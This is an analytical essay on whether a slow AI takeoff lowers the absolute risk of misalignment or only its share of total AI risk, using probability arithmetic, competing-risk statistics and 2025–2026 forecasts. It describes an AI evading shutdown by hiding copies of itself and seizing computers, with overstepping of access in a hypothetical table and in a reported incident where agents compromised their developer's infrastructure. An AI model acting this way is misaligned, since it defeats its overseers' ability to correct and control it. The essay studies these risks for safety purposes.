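# Does slow AI takeoff lower the risk of misalignment, or only its share of total AI risk?

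## Slow takeoff and the sources of AI risk

People who study AI risk often say that a slow takeoff makes misalignment less of a concern. *Takeoff* is the transition from AI with roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. An AI is *misaligned* when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and the worry is that a powerful enough one would cause an irreversible catastrophe.

The claim that misalignment matters less in a slow takeoff has two readings. The feedback claim is that gradual progress lets people notice and correct misaligned AI in time, which makes a misalignment catastrophe less likely. The share claim is that a long takeoff leaves more room for misuse, war and other dangers to grow, so misalignment is exactly as likely as before but makes up a smaller part of a larger total risk. Either claim could be true without the other. Testing them requires settling what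 "slow" means and which dangers count as separate from misalignment.

### What takeoff speed measures

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, defined the speed of takeoff as the time between the first AI near human level and an AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas. This takes days to months in a fast takeoff and years or decades in a slow one. They also offered an alternative endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The economy could reach that point years after a vastly superhuman system is running in a laboratory, because law, habit and the time it takes to build robots might slow adoption. For misalignment, the capability endpoint matters more, because a system can be dangerous before most firms have adopted it.

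Takeoff speed differs from *timelines*, the time until human-level AI arrives. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has compared the two in a two-by-two grid and judged short timelines with a slow takeoff to be the safest combination. A forecast that AI will match the best human researchers in 2027 is mostly about timelines, and the takeoff that follows could still last one year or thirty.

### Length, smoothness and the number of developers

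Besides describing calendar time, "slow" often implies that progress is smooth, meaning that each new system is only a little more capable than the last, and that several leading developers remain close in capability.

In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023), Hadshar and Dalton set out the best case they could find for OpenAI's strategy, without fully accepting it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) They treated "slow, continuous takeoff" as a single thing, though they noted that Altman usually says only "slow". But the reasons they gave depend on different properties. Society gets time to respond and coordinate if the takeoff is long, and AI is less likely to outpace safety measures overnight if it is smooth. Their hope that each generation of models can help align the next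 depends on smoothness even when the takeoff is fairly quick, as they pointed out.

A commenter objected that the post confused its terms and that "continuous takeoff" was a good name for the smooth kind. The reply distinguished speed, measured in time, from smoothness, measured in capability. A takeoff can be continuous but very short, or discontinuous but long.

Suppose capability is measured by an index that has to climb from 100, about human level, to 200. In one world, a new system appears every three days, each one point above the last, and the climb takes 300 days. In another, nothing happens for eight years, then a breakthrough adds 50 points, and after eight more years another breakthrough adds the rest. The first takeoff is fast but smooth, while the second is slow but very jumpy. Overseers in the fast world can study a hundred systems, each slightly stronger than the last, but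 have only three days for each. In the slow world they have years to prepare, but then face a system unlike anything they have studied.

Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what one measures. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read weblog on language models, described two models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, as incremental improvements that nonetheless crossed an invisible line, suddenly changing how models could be used by bringing many much harder coding problems within reach. *The November Revolution*, a chapter of an online book about the same period, reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rose from the low 70s to nearly 80%, which looks like a step. Over the same period, the length of task that models could handle on their own went from roughly two hours to nearly five, which looks more like a jump.

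Slow takeoff tends to involve more developers, but the number of developers is separate from the speed of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord treated a "multipolar" world, one with many comparable AI systems in different hands, as a likely result of slow takeoff, not as part of its definition. They expected it because commercial developers would license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether such a world would be better overall. Hadshar and Dalton also expected more actors and a wider spread of powerful models, though less so if timelines are short and today's leading companies are still in front. But a takeoff could be slow with only one developer, if a single government project advanced alone for twenty years, and half a dozen companies could race through a takeoff within a year. The distinction matters especially for the share claim, because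 several of the dangers that might grow during a long takeoff come from having many rivals rather than from the length alone.

### Misalignment and the other sources

Misalignment risk is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. AI risk also includes catastrophes in which AI plays a large part but unintended aims are not the cause. All the examples below are hypothetical.

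| Source of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Misalignment | An AI research assistant hides copies of itself so that nobody can switch it off, and later seizes the company's computers. |
| Misuse by people | A terrorist group has an obedient model design a pathogen. |
| War | One state bombs a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining a decisive lead, and the conflict turns nuclear. |
| Concentration of power | A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with loyal AI and no longer needs anyone's consent to rule. |
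| Accidents without misaligned aims | An AI that runs a continent's power grid trusts a faulty sensor and causes a collapse that lasts for months. |
| Competition or institutional failure | Firms and ministries hand over one decision after another because their rivals do, until no one can take the decisions back. |

These cases differ in whose purpose the AI was serving when the harm occurred. The pathogen model and the loyal soldiers do what someone wants. The grid controller is trying to do its job but gets a fact wrong. Only the research assistant has a purpose that nobody gave it.

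Real cases often involve more than one source of risk. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on automation inside the company, describes how OpenAI responded on July 20 after discovering that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service in which it trained its models, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its newest models for two weeks. The agents had done something nobody wanted, which points to misalignment. But the tighter restrictions suggest that the old ones were too loose, which is an institutional failure. If OpenAI had skipped the pause for fear of a rival, competition would have been a third source of risk.

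Comparing the sources of AI risk requires a rule for catastrophes with more than one source, so that they aren't counted twice. One workable rule is to count a catastrophe as misalignment if it would not have happened had the AI pursued the aims people intended. This is a broad definition of misalignment, since it includes cases that better security would also have prevented.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

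AI is now progressing very quickly in calendar time, mostly in small steps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged in August 2025 that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before but had involved no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. The main yardstick was the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, at which it succeeds half the time. That horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and about 135 in 2025.

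Figures from inside the laboratories show a similar pattern. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026), and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give the agents, rather than greater ability. The agents were also very uneven, succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness makes it hard to say when AI reaches "human level", and therefore when a takeoff begins.

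METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and interviews with about fifteen employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily narrow that range.

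Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster research must go to double the overall pace of AI progress. Capability grows with computing power and with better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the pace on their own. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, which pushes the labour speedup needed at present towards ten times. Cotra argues that this acceleration can compound, because better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI. Extended naively, the trend leads to superintelligence within a year.

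The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, reacted strongly to METR's finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning automated researchers that a company would choose over the best human team in the world if the human team had to work without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If both forecasts come true, the second step will follow the first in less than a year. In February the group had expected slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found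 that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) challenged forecasts extrapolated from METR's curve by comparing them with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times those Google sees. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. This is a good reason to distrust the forecast dates, since much of the evidence for acceleration comes from tidy tasks with clear answers. It has little bearing on whether progress is smooth, because a lower curve can be just as free of jumps.

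So the record so far supports the view that progress is smooth, and gives much weaker support, if any, to the view that takeoff will be long. Smoothness is about the size of each step. The length of a takeoff is the number of steps multiplied by the time each one takes, and that time can shrink while the steps stay the same size. Take a takeoff of ten equal steps at 135 days each, borrowing Greenblatt's figure for 2025. It lasts 1,350 days, or 3.7 years, which is slow by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition. Now let each step take four-fifths as long as the one before, because each new system speeds up work on the next. The total becomes

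135 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8) ≈ 603 days,

or about twenty months. Adding more steps barely lengthens it, since the sum can never exceed 675 days. Nothing in the shorter takeoff would look like a leap to someone comparing each system with the one before.

The four-fifths figure is invented, and the true ratio is unknown, but METR's finding suggests that it has recently been below one at one leading developer. Future measurements may also be less clear than past ones. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) describes the problem. Once models outgrow the tests, large jumps in capability become harder to distinguish from small ones.

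## Absolute risk and share of risk: definitions and arithmetic

Let M be misalignment risk, and let O be the probability of a catastrophe from all the other sources together. Both cover the same period, say from the first AI of roughly human ability to the end of the takeoff. Assume for now that M and O never overlap, so that every catastrophe counts towards one or the other. The total risk is M + O, and misalignment's share of it is

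share = M / (M + O).

M is an absolute risk, a probability out of all possible futures, including those in which nothing goes wrong. The share is a fraction of the bad futures only. A slow takeoff lowers M under the feedback claim, but changes only O under the share claim.

### How the share can fall

The share depends on nothing but the ratio of M to O. If both double, the total doubles and the share stays put. So going from a fast takeoff to a slow one lowers the share exactly when

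M(slow) / M(fast) < O(slow) / O(fast).

This happens if M shrinks by a larger factor than O, if M grows by a smaller factor than O, or if M shrinks while O grows. The invented figures below illustrate several of these cases.

| Hypothetical world | M | O | Total | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 20% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Slow, misalignment risk halves | 10% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
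| Slow, misalignment risk stays put | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Slow, misalignment risk rises | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Slow, both risks fall | 15% | 2% | 17% | 88% |

If we know only that the share fell from 80% to 50%, we can't tell whether misalignment risk halved, stayed the same or rose. We can work out only that the factor for O was four times the factor for M. This is true if M halves and O doubles, and also if M rises by a quarter and O is multiplied by five.

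The share claim, as defined here, fits only the world where both risks are 20%. The feedback claim requires a lower M, which two worlds in the table have. In one of them, misalignment's share of total risk rises even though M falls by a quarter, because the other risks fall by a larger proportion. Someone who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that misalignment risk was higher in that world.

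A slow takeoff can also lower misalignment risk while raising other risks. In the world where both risks are 10%, misalignment risk has halved and the other risks have doubled. Either change alone would have cut misalignment's share of the total from 80% to 67%, so the two changes contribute equally to the fall in its share.

Getting from a share back to an absolute risk takes one more number, the total:

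M = share × total risk.

If misalignment's share of total AI risk drops from 80% to 50%, the absolute risk of misalignment, M, falls only if the new total is less than 1.6 times the old one. Here the old total is 25%, so the new total must be below 40%.

Two estimates can give the same share of risk but very different absolute risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated since) reports two estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 5% in March 2026 (near-extinction included), with about 3 percentage points coming from AI. Ord's 2020 estimate was one in six, with about 10 points from AI. AI makes up 60% of the total in both, but the absolute risk from AI is more than three times as high in Ord's estimate. These figures are for AI's share of extinction risk, not misalignment's share of AI risk, but the arithmetic is the same.

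Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) has the opposite gap, because it estimates something close to M but does not estimate O. It gives a probability of about 5% for an existential catastrophe (roughly, one from which humanity never recovers) caused by misaligned AI seeking power. It leaves out scenarios that don't centre on this, such as AI that empowers the wrong people. Calculating misalignment's share of total risk would therefore require an estimate of O from another source.

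### One catastrophe can forestall another

Treating M and O as separate parts of a total hides the effect of timing. If a nuclear war destroys the world's data centres in the third year of a takeoff, no misaligned AI can seize control in the seventh. Statisticians call such dangers competing risks. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease and therefore can't die of the cancer.

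The natural tool here is the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Suppose misalignment has a constant hazard of 2% a year for ten years and nothing else can go wrong. The probability of getting through all ten years is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, which leaves

M = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18.1%.

Now add other sources with a hazard of 5% a year. For misalignment to cause the catastrophe at a given moment, the world has to reach that moment intact, and the chance of that now shrinks at 7% a year instead of 2%. Adding up the chances over every moment of the takeoff gives

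M = λM / (λM + λO) × (1 − e^(−(λM + λO)t)),

where λM and λO are the two hazards and t is the length of the takeoff in years. The bracket on the right is the probability that some catastrophe happens within t years, and the fraction in front is the chance that misalignment is the cause. *Solution to Exercise E2.1* (2021), from a university statistics course, derives the formula for any two independent risks with constant hazards. With the numbers above it gives

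M = (2/7) × (1 − e^(−0.7)) ≈ 14.4%.

M has dropped by almost four percentage points, though alignment is no better than before. The drop comes from cases in which another catastrophe happened before misalignment would have caused one. Total risk has risen from 18% to 50%.

With constant hazards, misalignment's share is simply λM / (λM + λO), here two sevenths or 29%, and the length of the takeoff drops out. Stretch the same takeoff to twenty years and M goes up from 14.4% to 21.5%, while the share stays at 29%. So a longer takeoff changes the share only if at least one of the hazards changes along the way. In that more realistic case the hazards are functions of time, and the formula becomes

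M = ∫ λM(u) S(u) du, from 0 to t,

where S(u) is the probability that no catastrophe of any kind has happened by time u. As *Estimation of the adjusted cause-specific cumulative probability using flexible regression models* points out, a single cause has a one-to-one link between its rate and its risk, and that link disappears once several causes are at work. Two worlds with the same misalignment hazard throughout can have different values of M.

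There are therefore two absolute risks of misalignment. Risk *with the other sources present* (14.4% in the example) is the probability that a misalignment catastrophe occurs when another catastrophe could happen first and prevent it. Risk *with the other sources removed* (18.1%) is the probability that it would occur if no other catastrophe could happen first. Medical statisticians call these crude and net risk, respectively.

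A fall in misalignment risk while other sources of risk are present is not enough to support the feedback claim. If the misalignment hazard stays at 2% a year over a ten-year takeoff while rivalry raises the other hazard from 1% to 5%, M falls from 17.3% to 14.4% even though people have caught no failures. *Censoring, Competing Events, and Multistate Models* (Gorfine and Nevo, 2026) makes the same point about drug trials: a treatment can change how many patients suffer one event by acting only on the hazard of another. Young and colleagues give an extreme example. If estrogen therapy instantly killed every patient through heart disease, nobody on it would die of prostate cancer, and a comparison with a placebo would show the therapy to be protective against death from prostate cancer. They recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, which for AI means always reporting a change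 in M together with the change in O.

Risk with the other sources removed avoids that problem, but it requires specifying how the other sources would be removed. Gorfine and Nevo think that imagining competing events away is often impossible or uninformative. In the case of AI, a treaty that ended the race between states would remove a cause of war, but it would also give developers more time to test their systems, so λM would change too. The figure of 18.1% assumes that λM stays the same. *Flexible parametric modelling of cause-specific hazards to estimate cumulative incidence functions* states that such a figure can be read as the probability of dying from one cause in a world without the others only if the causes are independent.

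The risk from misalignment (M) and the risk from other AI causes (O) probably aren't independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since a model that reliably does what people want also does what malicious people want. If so, work that lowers M would raise O. The two may also rise together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of competitive pressure that weakens safeguards, and notes that the branches of a probability calculation can be entirely separate even when their causes interact.

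How much this matters depends on how high the risks are. Dividing both hazards in the example by ten, to 0.2% and 0.5% a year, gives an M of 1.98% with the other sources removed and 1.93% with them present. Forestalling makes almost no difference for someone who thinks the total risk is a few per cent, but for someone who puts the risk at 50%, it can look like a substantial improvement in alignment.

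Forestalling also requires the earlier catastrophe to end the danger of misalignment. An engineered pandemic that kills two million people doesn't stop AI development, and a dictator who takes power with the help of obedient AI may later build a successor AI that isn't obedient. A misalignment catastrophe can still follow in cases like these, and the hazard may be higher than before.

### Shares of deaths and death rates

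Epidemiologists have long distinguished a share from a risk. *Proportionate mortality* is the fraction of all deaths due to one cause. A *death rate* is the number of deaths from that cause divided by the number of people who could have died of it.

In a hypothetical town, 4 in every 1,000 people die of cancer each year and 12 die of everything else, so cancer causes a quarter of deaths. Thirty years later, better heart treatment and safer roads have cut the other deaths to 4 in 1,000. Cancer still kills 4 in 1,000, but that is now half of all deaths. Cancer's share of deaths has doubled, yet residents are no more likely to die of it in any given year than their parents were at the same age.

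Researchers still use proportions, often because they have death certificates but no count of the people at risk. The proportional mortality ratio, for example, compares a cause's share of deaths in one group with its share in another. *An approach to adjust standardized mortality ratios for competing cause of death* points out that, in studies of workers, this ratio does not show how high overall mortality is. *Heterogeneity in proportional cardiovascular co-listing on cancer death certificates*, a study of American records from 1999 to 2020, uses a ratio of this kind and warns against interpreting it as a risk or a hazard.

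There is a rough repair. According to the paper on workers, multiplying the proportional ratio for a cause by the ratio of overall mortality approximately recovers the ratio for that cause. With exclusive sources of AI risk the same relation is exact:

M(slow) / M(fast) = ratio of the shares × ratio of the totals.

In the scenario where misalignment risk rises from 20% to 25%, total AI risk doubles and misalignment's share of it falls to 0.625 times its original value. Misalignment risk is therefore multiplied by 2 × 0.625 = 1.25.

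The estrogen trial that Young and colleagues reanalysed shows both problems in real data. Of 127 patients on the placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes. Of 125 on a high dose of estrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Prostate cancer's share of the 89 deaths in each group was 39% on the placebo and 29% on estrogen. Its absolute risk, calculated from the raw counts, was 28% on the placebo and 21% on estrogen. Both measures were lower on estrogen, but patients were no more likely to be alive. We can't tell from the counts alone how much of the difference arose because estrogen held back the cancer and how much because patients died of something else first.

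### Catastrophes with several causes

M and O overlap in practice. Classifying a catastrophe as misalignment whenever it would not have occurred if the AI had the intended aims avoids double counting. Other rules would also avoid it, and the choice of rule can greatly change misalignment's share of total risk.

Suppose the total risk is 30%. Misalignment alone accounts for 12 percentage points and other sources alone for another 12. The remaining 6 points come from catastrophes that require both, such as a misaligned AI that could escape only because a company had rushed and skipped its security checks.

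| How the joint cases count | M | O | Misalignment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As misalignment | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| As other sources | 12% | 18% | 40% |
| Half to each | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| In full under both | 18% | 18% | 60%, and the shares add up to 120% |

These rows describe the same world and differ only in the counting rule, so a comparison of fast and slow takeoff has to use one rule throughout. If slow takeoffs bring more catastrophes with tangled causes than fast ones do, the choice of rule matters more for slow takeoff. Two analysts using different rules could then agree on every probability and still disagree about whether misalignment's share of the risk went down.

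Joint cases may well be common. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg describe three layers of defence that must all fail before a threat kills everyone: preventing it, responding before it becomes global, and being resilient enough to survive it. In an extinction caused by AI, a misaligned system could cause the first failure and a weak government the second. People would have survived if the system had been aligned or the government stronger, so both are necessary causes. The rule used here assigns the whole case to misalignment, which makes M large and somewhat tilts any comparison of shares towards misalignment.

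Mortality statisticians face the same difficulty when a death certificate lists several diseases. *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes* found that counting a death under every cause mentioned produces rates that don't add up to the overall death rate, and used weights to divide each death among its causes.

AI risk categories can overlap heavily. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts on average saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from power centralisation, 16.6% from competitive dynamics and 12.8% from false information. Those five sum to about 90%. The experts gave at least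 10% to each of thirteen more and at least 5% to each of the remaining six, which brings the total to at least about 250%. The total could not exceed 100% if the categories were mutually exclusive.

The experts estimated absolute risk separately for each of the 24 categories, and the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or plain failure, and an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both that category and the one for weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the joint probability and that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Dividing the misalignment figure by the sum of all 24 would not give misalignment's share of total risk, because the sum counts some harms more than once.

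With some care, we can still compare categories. When the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures, their estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from about 17% to 9% for misalignment and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Misalignment had been about as likely as competitive dynamics to cause a catastrophe, but with these measures it was somewhat more likely, even though its own probability had nearly halved.

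### Unequal severity

A share of probability treats every catastrophe as equally bad. The encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* explains that this can be acceptable for existential catastrophes, because the difference in value between extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation is small compared with what either would destroy. The entry allows for exceptions, since a future full of suffering could be much worse than extinction, and some risks are more likely in worlds where a catastrophe would destroy more value.

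The assumption is much weaker for catastrophes from which people could recover. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A lower threshold includes more events of every kind, but the proportional increase is larger for some kinds than for others.

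*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 essay, shows how a share of risk depends on which catastrophes are counted. It estimates a 26% chance of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and separates loss of control over an AI system, which is close to misalignment, from all other causes. Loss of control accounts for 35% of all the catastrophes. But most of those are estimated to be unrecoverable, while most of the others are estimated to be recoverable, so loss of control accounts for 49% of unrecoverable catastrophes, or 5.7 percentage points out of 11.7. All of the inputs are point estimates, and many are guesses, but the share rises whenever loss-of-control catastrophes are more likely than the others to be unrecoverable.

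One way to include severity is to give each source a weight for how bad its typical catastrophe would be:

weighted share = wM × M / (wM × M + wO × O).

In the slow world where both risks are 20%, suppose a misalignment catastrophe is always permanent and other AI catastrophes do half as much damage on average. Misalignment's share, weighted by damage, is then 20 / (20 + 10), or 67%, instead of 50%. If a slow takeoff mostly adds disasters the world can recover from, misalignment's share of catastrophes may fall a good deal while its share of the expected damage falls very little.

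### Shares conditional on a catastrophe

Researchers often ask, "If AI causes an existential catastrophe, which kind will it be?" The answer is a *conditional share*, the probability of misalignment given that some catastrophe has happened. When the sources are mutually exclusive, this equals M / (M + O). Because the question assumes a catastrophe, the answer doesn't indicate how likely one is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain can give the same answer as someone who thinks it is a remote possibility.

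*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, from 2021, put this question to 135 researchers, of whom 75 replied. They divided 100% among five scenarios and a category for anything else. The median respondent gave 50% in total to three scenarios in which powerful misaligned AI takes control. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for one of those three, a takeover by a single superintelligence after a fast takeoff. The survey's organisers cautioned that respondents may merely have come to expect other scenarios to happen first. That alone could lower their answers to a conditional question, even if they found the scenario itself as plausible as before.

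M and O also depend on what one conditions on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* splits the probability of an existential outcome into a part that follows a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that occurs without one, such as through a gradual and permanent loss of human control. An analyst who counts only the first part leaves gradual loss of control out of both M and O. That would be an odd omission when comparing takeoff speeds, because a long takeoff leaves the most time for it to happen.

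Another easy mistake is to confuse the probability that a slow takeoff leads to a misalignment catastrophe with the probability that a misalignment catastrophe came from a slow takeoff. Suppose 80% of possible takeoffs are slow, with M at 10%, and 20% are fast, with M at 20%. A slow takeoff is then half as likely as a fast one to lead to a misalignment catastrophe, but two thirds of misalignment catastrophes happen in slow takeoffs because slow takeoffs are four times as common.

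### Making takeoff slower and learning that it is slow

"Misalignment risk is lower if takeoff is slow" can mean that slowing AI down would lower the risk, or that we should estimate a lower risk if we learn that takeoff is slow anyway. The probability of misalignment can differ between these two cases, because whatever makes takeoff slow may also affect misalignment directly.

Suppose half of all possible futures are cautious and half are races. M is 10% in the cautious futures and 30% in the races, whatever the speed of takeoff. Takeoff is slow in 80% of the cautious futures and 20% of the races. Before anyone knows the speed, M is 20%. Someone who learns that takeoff is slow can conclude that they are probably in a cautious future, and should revise M to

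0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

If they had learned that takeoff was fast, the answer would have been 26%. The gap is large, but a government that slowed a race by rationing chips would gain none of it, because the race would continue and M would still be 30%.

Slow takeoff could also be correlated with higher M. If takeoff were slow because of hundreds of halts like OpenAI's two-week pause in July, that would be evidence that alignment is hard, which should raise our estimate of M. The halts might still make M lower than it would have been without them.

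We can roughly estimate the difference from the scenario tree in the 2023 essay on loss of control. The tree branches on the intensity of competition, then takeoff speed, then the number of leading AI systems, and finally whether the AI is misaligned. Intense competition raises the probability of a fast takeoff from 30% under mild competition to 50%, and it also makes misalignment more likely. Multiplying through the branches gives a misaligned AI in 72% of the fast takeoffs and 58% of the slow ones, a gap of 14 points. Giving fast and slow takeoffs the same mix of intense and mild competition narrows the gap to 12 points, so on these guesses most of the apparent benefit of slow takeoff would remain. But the tree's percentages apply only to futures that end in an AGI-related catastrophe, so they bear on the conditional share and not on M. The calculation also corrects for no common cause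 other than competition.

The average hazard can also decline over time even if no possible future becomes safer. Young and colleagues explain that the hazards of two groups of patients can diverge merely because different patients survive in each. If the misalignment hazard is 4% a year in half of all possible futures, because alignment is hard, and zero in the other half, the average hazard starts at 2%. After ten years without a catastrophe it is 1.6%, because a third of the dangerous futures have already ended and safe futures make up more of those that remain. People living through such a takeoff could reasonably feel somewhat safer, but their own efforts at correction would not have caused the decline.

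"Making takeoff slower" can also mean several different actions. An international cap on computing power would slow every developer at once. A licensing law in one country would slow that country's firms and might let a rival take the lead. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would slow takeoff but raise the risk of war. These actions might all add the same number of years to takeoff, but each would result in different values of M and O.

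## The claim that slow takeoff lets misalignment be corrected

The feedback claim, that people in a slow takeoff will correct misaligned AI in time, depends on four things. Weaker systems have to fail visibly before stronger ones can do irreversible harm. Developers have to be able to learn something about the stronger systems from those failures. They have to find a remedy in time, and every developer who matters has to adopt it.

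Correction requires all four conditions, so its probability is the product of four probabilities. The figures below are invented, and each is the probability that a condition holds given that the ones above it do.

| Link | What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A weaker system misbehaves and people notice, before a stronger one can do irreversible harm | 90% |
| Relevance | What people learn from the failure also holds for stronger systems | 70% |
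| Remedy | Developers find a fix in time | 80% |
| Adoption | Every developer who matters uses it | 60% |

Each link is more likely to hold than to break, yet the whole chain holds less than a third of the time:

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30.

Suppose misalignment risk would be 20% without correction. The chain lowers it to 20% × (1 − 0.30), or about 14%. The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so the weakest link limits how much improving the others can help. If people noticed every failure, the risk would fall only to about 13%, whereas raising adoption from 60% to 90% would lower it to about 11%.

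A fast takeoff also allows some correction, so the benefit of a slow one is only the difference between the two. If the chain holds 10% of the time in a fast takeoff, misalignment risk is 18%, and a slow takeoff lowers it by four percentage points rather than six. The example also assumes a single dangerous fault. With two faults and independent corrections, the chance of fixing both is 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%.

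### Why more time should help

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave two of the main reasons to think a slow takeoff would let people correct misalignment. They argued that safety research done long before takeoff may turn out to be useless, because nobody knows what form advanced AI will take and researchers may work on the wrong design. Researchers in a slow takeoff would know much better what they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. There would also be far more of them. As concern spread, public support might match or exceed support for work on climate change, which could produce perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. A slower takeoff also leaves time for more research steps that have to happen in sequence. Extra people do little to speed these up, because one experiment depends on the result of another.

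The "hundreds of times" figure is a guess about how the public will react, and it measures effort rather than solutions. A hundredfold increase in effort is fewer than seven doublings, so if each doubling adds about the same amount to the chance of success, the whole increase adds less than seven times as much as a single doubling.

Altman's preference for short timelines with a slow takeoff rests partly on the same idea. He wrote in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a slower takeoff gives people more time to work out empirically how to make AI safe, and to adapt. He thought short timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of a *compute overhang*, spare computing power that could let AI advance suddenly once someone found a way to use it.

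In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Dalton reconstruct an argument for wanting AI sooner in order to have more time during takeoff. On this view, a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, and most of the useful safety work might happen in that period. Time during takeoff is also worth more for regulation, since governments usually respond to things that have already happened, and then need time to draft, approve and carry out new rules. Hadshar and Dalton also suggest that leading developers could agree to slow down once an evaluation had revealed a dangerous capability. A commenter objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. That is a fair objection to the strategy, but it doesn't count against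 the claim that misalignment could be corrected if takeoff is slow.

The most ambitious mechanism uses each generation of AI to help align the next. In Hadshar and Dalton's example, GPT-5 helps align GPT-6. This assumes that building an AI that helps with alignment research is much easier than solving alignment, that judging such research is easier than doing it, and that the helper is not itself dangerous. The argument is that if today's models don't threaten humanity's survival, they can help build a slightly better helper that doesn't either, and so on. Another commenter doubted that judging the research would be easier, because once AI is cleverer than its overseers, they can only ask it questions whose answers they don't know.

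None of these mechanisms works unless developers respond to what they see. In 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, interviewed four researchers who were optimistic that people would solve AI safety "by default". One of them, Rohin Shah, summarised the conversations in the Alignment Newsletter. Shah expected people to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build misaligned AI. Adam Gleave expected the field to have many more powerful techniques for safety work as it got closer to AGI. The economist Robin Hanson thought effort would be far more effective once there was a clear problem or a concrete design to work on, so he wanted only about a hundred people working on safety for now. Paul Christiano thought early failures to solve alignment were weak evidence of how hard it is, because researchers usually either solve a clean algorithmic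 problem within ten years or prove that they can't. Shah disagreed, since alignment has no clean formal statement and may well take longer.

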